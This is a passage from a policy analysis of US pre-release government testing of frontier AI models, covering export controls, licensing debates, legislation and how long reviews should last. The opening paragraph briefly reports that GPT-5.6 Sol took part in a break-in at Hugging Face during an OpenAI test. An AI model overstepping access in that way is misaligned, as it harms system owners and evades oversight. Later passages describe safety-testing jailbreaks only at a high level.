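OpenAI's public launch came 13 days after the preview began, while Anthropic's models had been unavailable to the public for almost three weeks. OpenAI's delay was probably less disruptive, because no customers lost a model they already relied on. The talks concerned the public launch, but later in July GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in at Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests.

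### Whether the Anthropic order continued an old quarrel

Some critics suspect that officials were punishing Anthropic. In October 2025, Sacks had accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," The Decoder reported. Regulatory capture means that a company shapes rules to protect itself from competitors. In early 2026, the company's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance led to the supply-chain designation and an order to federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

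Courts have disagreed about that designation. In the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a federal judge in the Northern District of California found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, and wrote of the government's evidence that "the record is slim." In September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Neither case concerned the June export controls, but the California ruling makes it more plausible that retaliation motivated them.

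Other evidence supports the suspicion. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable abilities, although OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could reproduce what Amazon's researchers had got from Fable. The 90-minute deadline left little time to check the report.

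There is also good evidence that the order was not linked to the Pentagon dispute. The warning came from a company with at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic, and the NSA had its own worries about the partner list. Relations had improved in the spring, when the government approved most of that list. Two weeks after the order, officials also restricted OpenAI, although Altman was on good enough terms with Trump to sit beside him at the G7 summit that month. The government then lifted the order once Anthropic had improved its safeguards. Sacks denied any link, but his denial adds little because he was one of Anthropic's main critics.

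The security concern was probably real, but the quarrel may have affected how officials acted on it. They held weeks of talks with OpenAI before its launch but gave Anthropic an ultimatum after its model was released. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, but a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no sign before the ultimatum that the government saw Fable as a threat. If the official is right, Anthropic's refusal could explain the harsher treatment, even if the quarrel played no part.

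### Whether this amounts to licensing

People with very different politics call the American system a "de facto licensing regime." They include the left-leaning Center for American Progress and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, who used the phrase in an interview with Semafor. (The same label in *The Many Open Questions* is not independent support, because Conner also wrote the Center's article.) Their argument has roughly five steps:

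1. A company needs a licence in practice if it cannot safely release a product without official approval, whatever the law calls that approval.
2. In June, officials showed that they could take a model off the market within hours and without a published standard.
3. Other developers know this, so they have reason to treat a request as an order.
4. OpenAI accepted limits it did not want and launched broadly only after officials were satisfied.
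5. Officials also approved which customers got the model first.

The administration says developers do not need permission to release a model. The June order bars interpreting its testing provisions as a licence requirement, and OpenAI has described its cooperation as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026).

Kessler's testimony is the best evidence for the third step. Representative Ami Bera asked him how the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the order's voluntary path, a reply that a company's lawyers would probably read as a threat.

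The fourth step is weaker. A source told Axios that OpenAI had started working with officials on the release before the order against Anthropic. OpenAI might have agreed to a limited launch even without that order, to keep good relations with the government or because it shared some of the concerns. One company's decision is also weak evidence of how every developer would behave.

The White House is right that no general law requires developers to get approval before a launch. But the critics' description fits better for the most capable models in June and July. Officials asked for limits, ran tests and influenced who got access, and they had just shown what could happen to a company that resisted. The system also lacked the protections of ordinary licensing, such as published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal, which is why Transformer called it the "worst version"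 of a licensing regime.

The Center for American Progress also worries about abuse. For example, an administration could secretly give one party's national committee a new model before an election and deny it to the other. The Center offers no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It argues that Congress should require disclosure and court review before any president has the chance to do this.

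### Binding tests, voluntary tests or none

Supporters of binding tests want Congress to set the standard, so that developers can't refuse testing and officials can't make up rules overnight. They include Anthropic, the Center for American Progress and a coalition of advocacy groups. In September the coalition, which includes Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, asked the Senate for government safety standards and mandatory independent audits. Rozenshtein also concludes that Congress must act if the government is going to decide whether frontier models can be available.

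One good objection to a legal duty to test is that it does little if the testers can't keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, examined a proposal to require CAISI to evaluate models before release. Under the proposal, CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. CAISI might miss many deadlines on its current budget. Congress could address this by providing money and staff when it imposes the duty.

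The White House officially supports voluntary testing, and OpenAI accepts it if the process becomes predictable. Voluntary testing can start without a new law and change quickly as models improve. It also encourages companies to send engineers who can explain the model, as OpenAI did in July. However, the developers that most need testing may refuse. For a voluntary system to have clear limits, there would also need to be a public rule on when the government may use export controls against a company that declines, so that developers know whether they are free to refuse.

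Danny Jenkins, who heads the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that the government should help organisations strengthen their defences instead of vetting models, because criminals don't obey export rules. At a demonstration, he had used a weaker Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. His argument is strong for attacks that older or open-weight models already make possible, but weaker for a model that can do something new, because a hospital that takes months to install patches would benefit from a warning before the release.

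Sacks argues for light regulation because of Chinese competition. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that he called it "concerning" when Kimi K3, a Chinese model, took first place on a public coding leaderboard in July. The leaderboard measures how well models build websites, not how well they hack, and Kimi K3 trailed the best American models in the British and American cyber tests that month. Chinese competition is still a good reason to keep reviews short and predictable. Sacks does not oppose every intervention, since he defended the June order.

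### Which laws and proposals would require a government test

Most binding rules require developers to test their own models or publish information about them. Very few would have government testers examine a model before its release.

| Law or proposal | Status | Main duty or power | Government test before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | Developers test models, reduce risks and report incidents | No, but regulators can test a model |
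| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's | No |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill of 2025 | Not passed | Developers join a federal testing programme before release | Yes |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Not passed | Developers take reasonable care; officials can block unsafe models | Not in the reported terms |
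| Proposal examined by the Institute for Security and Technology | Not law | CAISI evaluates models | Yes, but CAISI can't block release |
| Amodei's November 2026 plan | Not law | Outside testing and risk assessments | Not necessarily by the government |

**The European Union.** The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk," which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, including with simulated attacks. They must also reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

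Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model itself if the developer's information is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Under Article 93, it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The EU therefore has a clear legal basis for getting access to models for testing and for ordering their withdrawal, powers that are missing or disputed in the United States. But a developer does not need the Commission's approval to launch, and nothing in the Act guarantees that European testers get access to a model before launch. A company can also launch elsewhere and keep the model out of Europe.

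The main duties in California's law apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train. They must publish a safety plan and a report on each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law will require incident reports within 72 hours. These rules could help officials learn from an incident, but neither law lets the state test the model.

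The clearest requirement for government testing is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It would create a testing programme at the Energy Department and bar developers from releasing the most advanced systems unless they took part. Developers that broke the rule would face fines of at least $1 million a day. A year later, the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

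*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators were discussing a different approach that September, in which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) added that the draft would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. This would provide a much stronger legal basis for delaying a release than export law does. But a developer might satisfy the secretary with its own test results, and the power to block a model would go to the same department that issued the June order.

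Overriding state laws is also contentious. The groups that wrote to the Senate in September want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress overrode the California and New York laws without requiring federal tests, the public could have less information than it does now.

Other proposals deal with only part of the problem. Senator John Kennedy planned an AI "kill switch" bill, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). A kill switch would help after a dangerous release but would not give hospitals any notice. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell published principles for legislation that included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*). Any bill that has not passed by the time the current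 Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing in June, just before the order against his company. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he wanted the tests to cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He also wanted the government to be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protections against political favouritism.

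In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation: mandatory risk assessments, testing by outsiders, evaluators based inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. The plan goes further than most bills because it would apply to a model while its developer is still building it. However, private evaluators could do the testing, so CAISI or the NSA would not necessarily get access to a model before release.

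Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture." In August he had said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI," a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences. Fortune (2026) reported Amodei's reply that it depends on what the regulation is, and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies. Rules that apply only to the largest developers would exempt most start-ups, which weakens Sacks's charge.

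But slowing every frontier company could still help whichever one is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related objection from the opposite political direction. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but he does not want AI companies to regulate themselves. He also points out that Anthropic is ahead and preparing to sell shares to the public. A law could partly answer both objections by having the government choose the testers and set the standard, and by letting developers challenge the results in court.

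## How long testing should take when release is urgent

Under the June order, the US government can test a new model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other partners. A month is about long enough to test a model's hacking ability if the tests already exist, but far too short to fix the flaws it can find. At the rate maintainers patched Anthropic's findings in 2026, they would need more than ten months to fix 1,000 flaws. By then, anyone could probably download a model able to find the same flaws.

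### Three clocks

How long testing should take depends on three periods. The first is the time testers need to learn what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The second is the time software makers need to fix the flaws the model can find. The third is the time until somebody else has a model with the same ability that the government has not reviewed.

| Clock | Durations reported so far |
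|---|---|
| Testing | Three working days to about four weeks |
| Patching | Two weeks on average for early fixes, more than five months for many flaws |
| Rival | About three weeks for a closed model, four to seven months for open-weight models |

The two patching figures are probably consistent. Anthropic reported in May that a severe flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably covers only flaws already patched. At that point, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 severe flaws reported to them. By then Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws of all severities, according to Coopersmith. Even if every patch up to 2 November had fixed one of those, about 60% would still have been open on that date, apart from any reports Anthropic withdrew.

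A rival can match a new model within weeks. AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which roughly matched Claude Mythos Preview, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But if both companies submit their models for review, officials can ask both to wait. The time available for testing then depends on how soon a comparable model appears outside the scheme, most likely an open-weight one. In July, AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind.

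A foreign government could have such a model sooner and keep it secret. CSIS wrote in July that, by most assessments, China either already had these capabilities or would develop them in just under a year.

Once a comparable unreviewed model is public, holding back the new one no longer protects hospitals from AI that can find vulnerabilities in their software. A review can still show whether the new model is more dangerous than the public one and whether its safeguards work.

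### How 90 days became 30

In May, Axios reported that the planned order would ask developers to share models at least 90 days before public release. The leaked draft instead allowed up to 90 days before release to partners, according to The Washington Times (2026). Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR.

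President Trump planned to sign the draft on 21 May in front of the heads of AI companies. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly told him the industry feared that a voluntary review could turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead.

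Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI also spoke to Trump shortly before the cancellation, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. One source explained the decision to Axios by saying that Trump "just hates regulation."

AI companies and Sacks warned that a 90-day review would be too burdensome in such a fast-moving industry, according to WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*. An industry source asked Axios whether a company could share its model with allied governments for their own safety tests during those 90 days.

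The administration also faced pressure to act. Days before the planned signing, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged the president to make testing mandatory. Executives at several of the largest AI companies told the administration that it could not put off an order forever, because their models were getting more powerful. According to WIRED, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, revived the order with help from Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

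Trump approved the 30-day version on the night of 1 June and signed it the next day. WIRED's unnamed sources said he felt 30 days had enough industry support. They gave no technical reason for the number, so it was probably a political compromise.

Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quoted Politico as calling the shorter review the industry's "latest victory." Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called it only a "minor win," because officials still set the threshold and help choose the partners.

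The order published in the Federal Register counts the 30 days back from a model's release to "other trusted partners," although WIRED described them as a period before public release. The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that public release typically comes after the partner phase, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 with partners for 13 days. If a developer used the full 30 days and then did the same, the public would get its model after 43 days.

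Most outside defenders can start searching their own software only when the partner phase begins, so that phase matters more for patching than the government's 30 days. However, the order sets no minimum length for it. Shortening the government's review from 90 days to 30 would do defenders little harm if partners then had two months with the model, but a great deal if the public launch came the next day.

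### What testers can do in a month

Outside testers have usually had less than a month. The examples below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. An AI model compiled this list from public documents, and the list's publisher spot-checked it. The list includes only tests with a published duration, so these tests may not be typical.

| Model | Tester | Time |
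|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |

Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It gave no formal assessment because it expected that developing the necessary experiments would take too long.

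The European Union's code of practice for developers describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks. The American limit of 30 calendar days usually contains 20 to 22 business days, so it just meets that standard if testers get the full 30 days. But a developer can offer less time.

Extra time lets testers design tests for the particular model, fix errors in them and run them again, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. This can prevent both false alarms and missed abilities. Longer testing also takes up the developer's staff time and can delay the launch.

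For hacking tests, preparation is a bigger obstacle than running time. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on AISI's Zero Energy network took 42.6 hours. Eleven runs of that length would take about 20 days in sequence, or roughly two days in parallel. But AISI needed five months to build the network, so testers have to start preparing before a new model arrives.

The right length for a review also depends on how many models need one. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every model were reviewed, testers would have an average of two under review at a time with 30-day reviews and six with 90-day reviews. CAISI has only about $10 million a year, so unless it got more staff, testers could end up giving each model less attention in a longer review.

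A month is a reasonable limit for testing one model on existing practice networks. It is probably too short to develop a new kind of test or to recruit volunteers and measure how much the model helps them.

### A thousand flaws after 30, 60 and 90 days

Suppose a new model can find 1,000 real flaws in open-source programs that hospitals and utilities use, and its developer has just reported them all for review. The example rests on these assumptions:

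- The number 1,000 is illustrative.
- Reviewers confirm 26 flaws a day. This is the average between 22 May, when Anthropic's count stood at 1,726 according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* (2026), and 2 November, when Anthropic's dashboard showed 6,009.
- Maintainers release 3.2 patches a day, the average over the same 164 days, when the count rose from 97 to 629.
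- Nobody finds any more flaws, and a flaw counts as closed once its patch is out, even if no hospital has installed it. Both simplifications make the results look better than they would be in practice.

The first row of the table uses the published rates. The other two keep the same rate of review but assume faster repairs.

| Patches maintainers can release per day | Open after 30 days | After 60 days | After 90 days |
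|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2, the published average | 90% | 81% | 71% |
| 16, illustrative | 52% | 4% | 0% |
| 100, the rate for companies' own code | 22% | 0% | 0% |

At the published rates, even the 90 days in the May draft would leave 71% of the flaws unpatched. Giving maintainers money and staff would help, but adding reviewers would not, because patching is the slower step.

The rate of 100 a day comes from businesses that repaired their own code. Anthropic reported that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Volunteer maintainers are unlikely to match that rate, but when patching is that fast, review can take longer than the repairs. At 26 confirmations a day, reviewers would need 39 days to review all 1,000 flaws, however quickly maintainers worked.

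The published averages are rough. The May counts cover only Mythos Preview, while the November counts include other Claude models, so the real pace may have been slower. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them.

The order of repairs also matters. If maintainers fixed the worst 100 flaws first, at 3.2 patches a day, they would finish them in about 31 days. But one project's maintainers usually can't take over another's repairs, so some projects would finish long before others. Still, a month's notice could help a lot if reviewers quickly identified the flaws that most endanger hospitals and utilities.

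The software industry usually publishes a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The 90-day draft would have fitted that practice better than the final order does, whether or not that was intended. But the 90 days for patching can pass while partners use the model, so the government doesn't need to keep the model to itself for three months to give software makers that time.

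### What delay costs

While defenders wait for testing to finish, they can't use the new model, but they can still do a lot with existing ones. They made the 2,100 repairs in three weeks with a model already on the market. Waiting therefore deprives them only of the new model's improvement over the best one they have. That improvement was large for Mythos Preview, which helped Mozilla find more than ten times as many Firefox flaws as its predecessor did. However, an improvement of that size would also help attackers, so the models defenders most want are often the ones that most need testing.

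There is little public evidence on how much revenue developers lose when reviews delay a release. Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that a company that takes part in a review launches later than one that doesn't. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, the Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advise customers to prepare for possible delays. They also warn that developers that don't take part may find it harder to win government contracts.

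A 30-day review could delay a launch by less than 30 days if government testers work while the developer prepares the model for release. Developers already spend weeks preparing a finished model for the public. OpenAI, for example, spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6's safeguards. But officials have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, which shortens the overlap.

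The risk analysis firm RANE argues that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their models. Thirty days is between a seventh and a quarter of the lead that AISI estimated for closed models over open ones. A delay of that length has a real commercial cost if customers switch and do not come back.

But the developer can keep improving its models during the review, so its technical lead need not shrink by 30 days. Delay may also slow some competitors, because they can't train on a model's answers to copy its abilities until they have access to the model. The argument about China is stronger against a review with no clear end, because developers can't plan a launch around it.

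According to WIRED, Bessent wanted to explore a similar arrangement with China but had to wait until the administration settled its own policy. If Chinese developers also held back their strongest models for testing, American companies would lose less by waiting. Defenders would also have more time to patch software before those models' weights became public.

Companies can also run their most capable systems internally before releasing them to the public. The America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* estimates that in early 2026 the models available only to developers' staff were about two months ahead of public ones. OpenAI, for example, announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

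The institute, a think tank close to Trump, warns that spies could steal such a model or an employee could misuse it before the government knew it existed. Delaying the public launch doesn't reduce either danger, and it gives the developer more time to use abilities that nobody else has.

### What haste costs

Short tests can underestimate a model's abilities. GPT-5.5's performance on AISI's practice network was still rising after 100 million tokens, as the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown noted in a post quoted by monkfrom.earth. Testers with only a few days may have to choose between longer runs and enough repeat runs to get a reliable success rate. They also have less time to improve the scaffold.

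Haste can also leave safeguards untested. In six hours, AISI's experts developed a universal jailbreak that got past GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious hacking request they tried, The Decoder reported. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem stopped AISI from checking the final version. A few more days might have been enough to fix the configuration and repeat the test.

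As safeguards improve, testers may need longer to test them, so even if a week was enough for an older model, it may not be enough for the next one. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that the better-protected one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak for some kinds of request. The institute still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

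More testing time does not guarantee safety either, and a review that required perfect safeguards would never end. Testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards, yet Amazon's researchers found a narrower jailbreak within two days of launch.

Developers cannot withdraw an open-weight model after publishing its weights, even if a hasty test missed a dangerous capability. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights 11 days after launching the model, which left time for only a preliminary government assessment.

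An unnecessary month's delay does some harm to defenders and the developer, but the developer can still release the model afterwards. The case for a longer review is strongest for open-weight models, because their weights cannot be recalled once released, but the August framework reportedly excludes them.

### Early access and restricted versions

Giving trusted partners early access lets patching start before attackers can use the model. Mythos Preview's partners had nine weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5. Large partners found and fixed many flaws in their own products in that time, but volunteer projects progressed more slowly. More than six weeks into the programme, six out of seven of the severe open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

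Each new partner also brings more staff and passwords that a thief could target. A small group is easier to protect but leaves out most of the organisations that need help. A rural hospital with no security staff probably gains more from having its software supplier in the programme than from getting the model itself. The supplier can fix its software once for all its customers, but this doesn't help a hospital whose supplier has gone out of business.

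Allied governments may have to wait as well. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes the American review as an "exclusive" preview before any other partner gets access. If British testers had to wait until it ended, they would have less time, or none, to test the model before its public launch. The two governments could instead test at the same time, as they did with Kimi K3, if the order's confidentiality rules allowed it.

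Most customers lose less by waiting for a full release if they can use a restricted public version, such as Anthropic's Fable, for work other than finding flaws. Meanwhile, vetted defenders, such as a hospital's software supplier, can search for flaws with the fuller Mythos. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program similarly lets security professionals use other models without certain safeguards.

This arrangement depends on effective safeguards. Anthropic wrote on 22 May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of models as capable as Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later, it launched Fable 5 with new protections that it considered adequate. Vetting can also fail, as officials feared when Anthropic added partners to its list in June.

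Strict filters can also block legitimate work, and vetting takes time and paperwork. A security professional at a bank can probably qualify more easily than a volunteer maintainer or a water utility's part-time contractor. A developer that publishes its model's weights can't use this approach, because users can remove the restrictions.

### Testing earlier, and testing again

Testers can finish much of their work well before launch if they start while the developer is still improving the model. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, six days before release. Through early testing, the government could also learn about models that only a developer's staff can use.

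The America First Policy Institute offers three ways to extend the American scheme to such models. The government could interpret the existing framework to cover them, require developers to hand them over, or have developers report the models' abilities regularly, perhaps monthly. A monthly report would be much less work than a full test and would give testers time to prepare. But officials would have to trust the developer's measurements, and a voluntary system would miss companies that chose not to take part.

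Testers would still have to repeat their most important tests near the launch, when the model and its safeguards are finished. Longer access also gives thieves more chances to steal the model, so a company might reasonably let testers use an early model only on the company's own computers.

Permanent test sites save time without giving anyone extra access to the model. An agency can build practice networks, clear its staff and agree on security rules before a developer contacts it. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards and a contact person at each company, so that the two sides spend less time negotiating. With this preparation, testers could use most of the 30 days for testing.

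Agencies would still have to keep adding test networks and keep some of them secret, because a developer that knows a test well can train its model to do better on it. Water and power companies would gain little from test networks that imitate only office computers.

Retesting after release can catch changes that a single review misses. The GPT-5.6 models became generally available in July, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* describes new versions of Sol and Luna released in August. A 30-day review of each update could take as long as the interval between updates. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving outside testers basic access for minor updates and much deeper access when a model's abilities increase sharply. A short standard test could show which updates need the longer review, though it might miss an ability that only appears with a better scaffold.

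CSIS supports both the 30-day review and further testing after release, with academics and nonprofit groups taking part. Testing after release lets more people look for problems, including those a secret review leaves out. But attackers have the model at the same time, and a hospital that needs months to install a patch gets its warning late.
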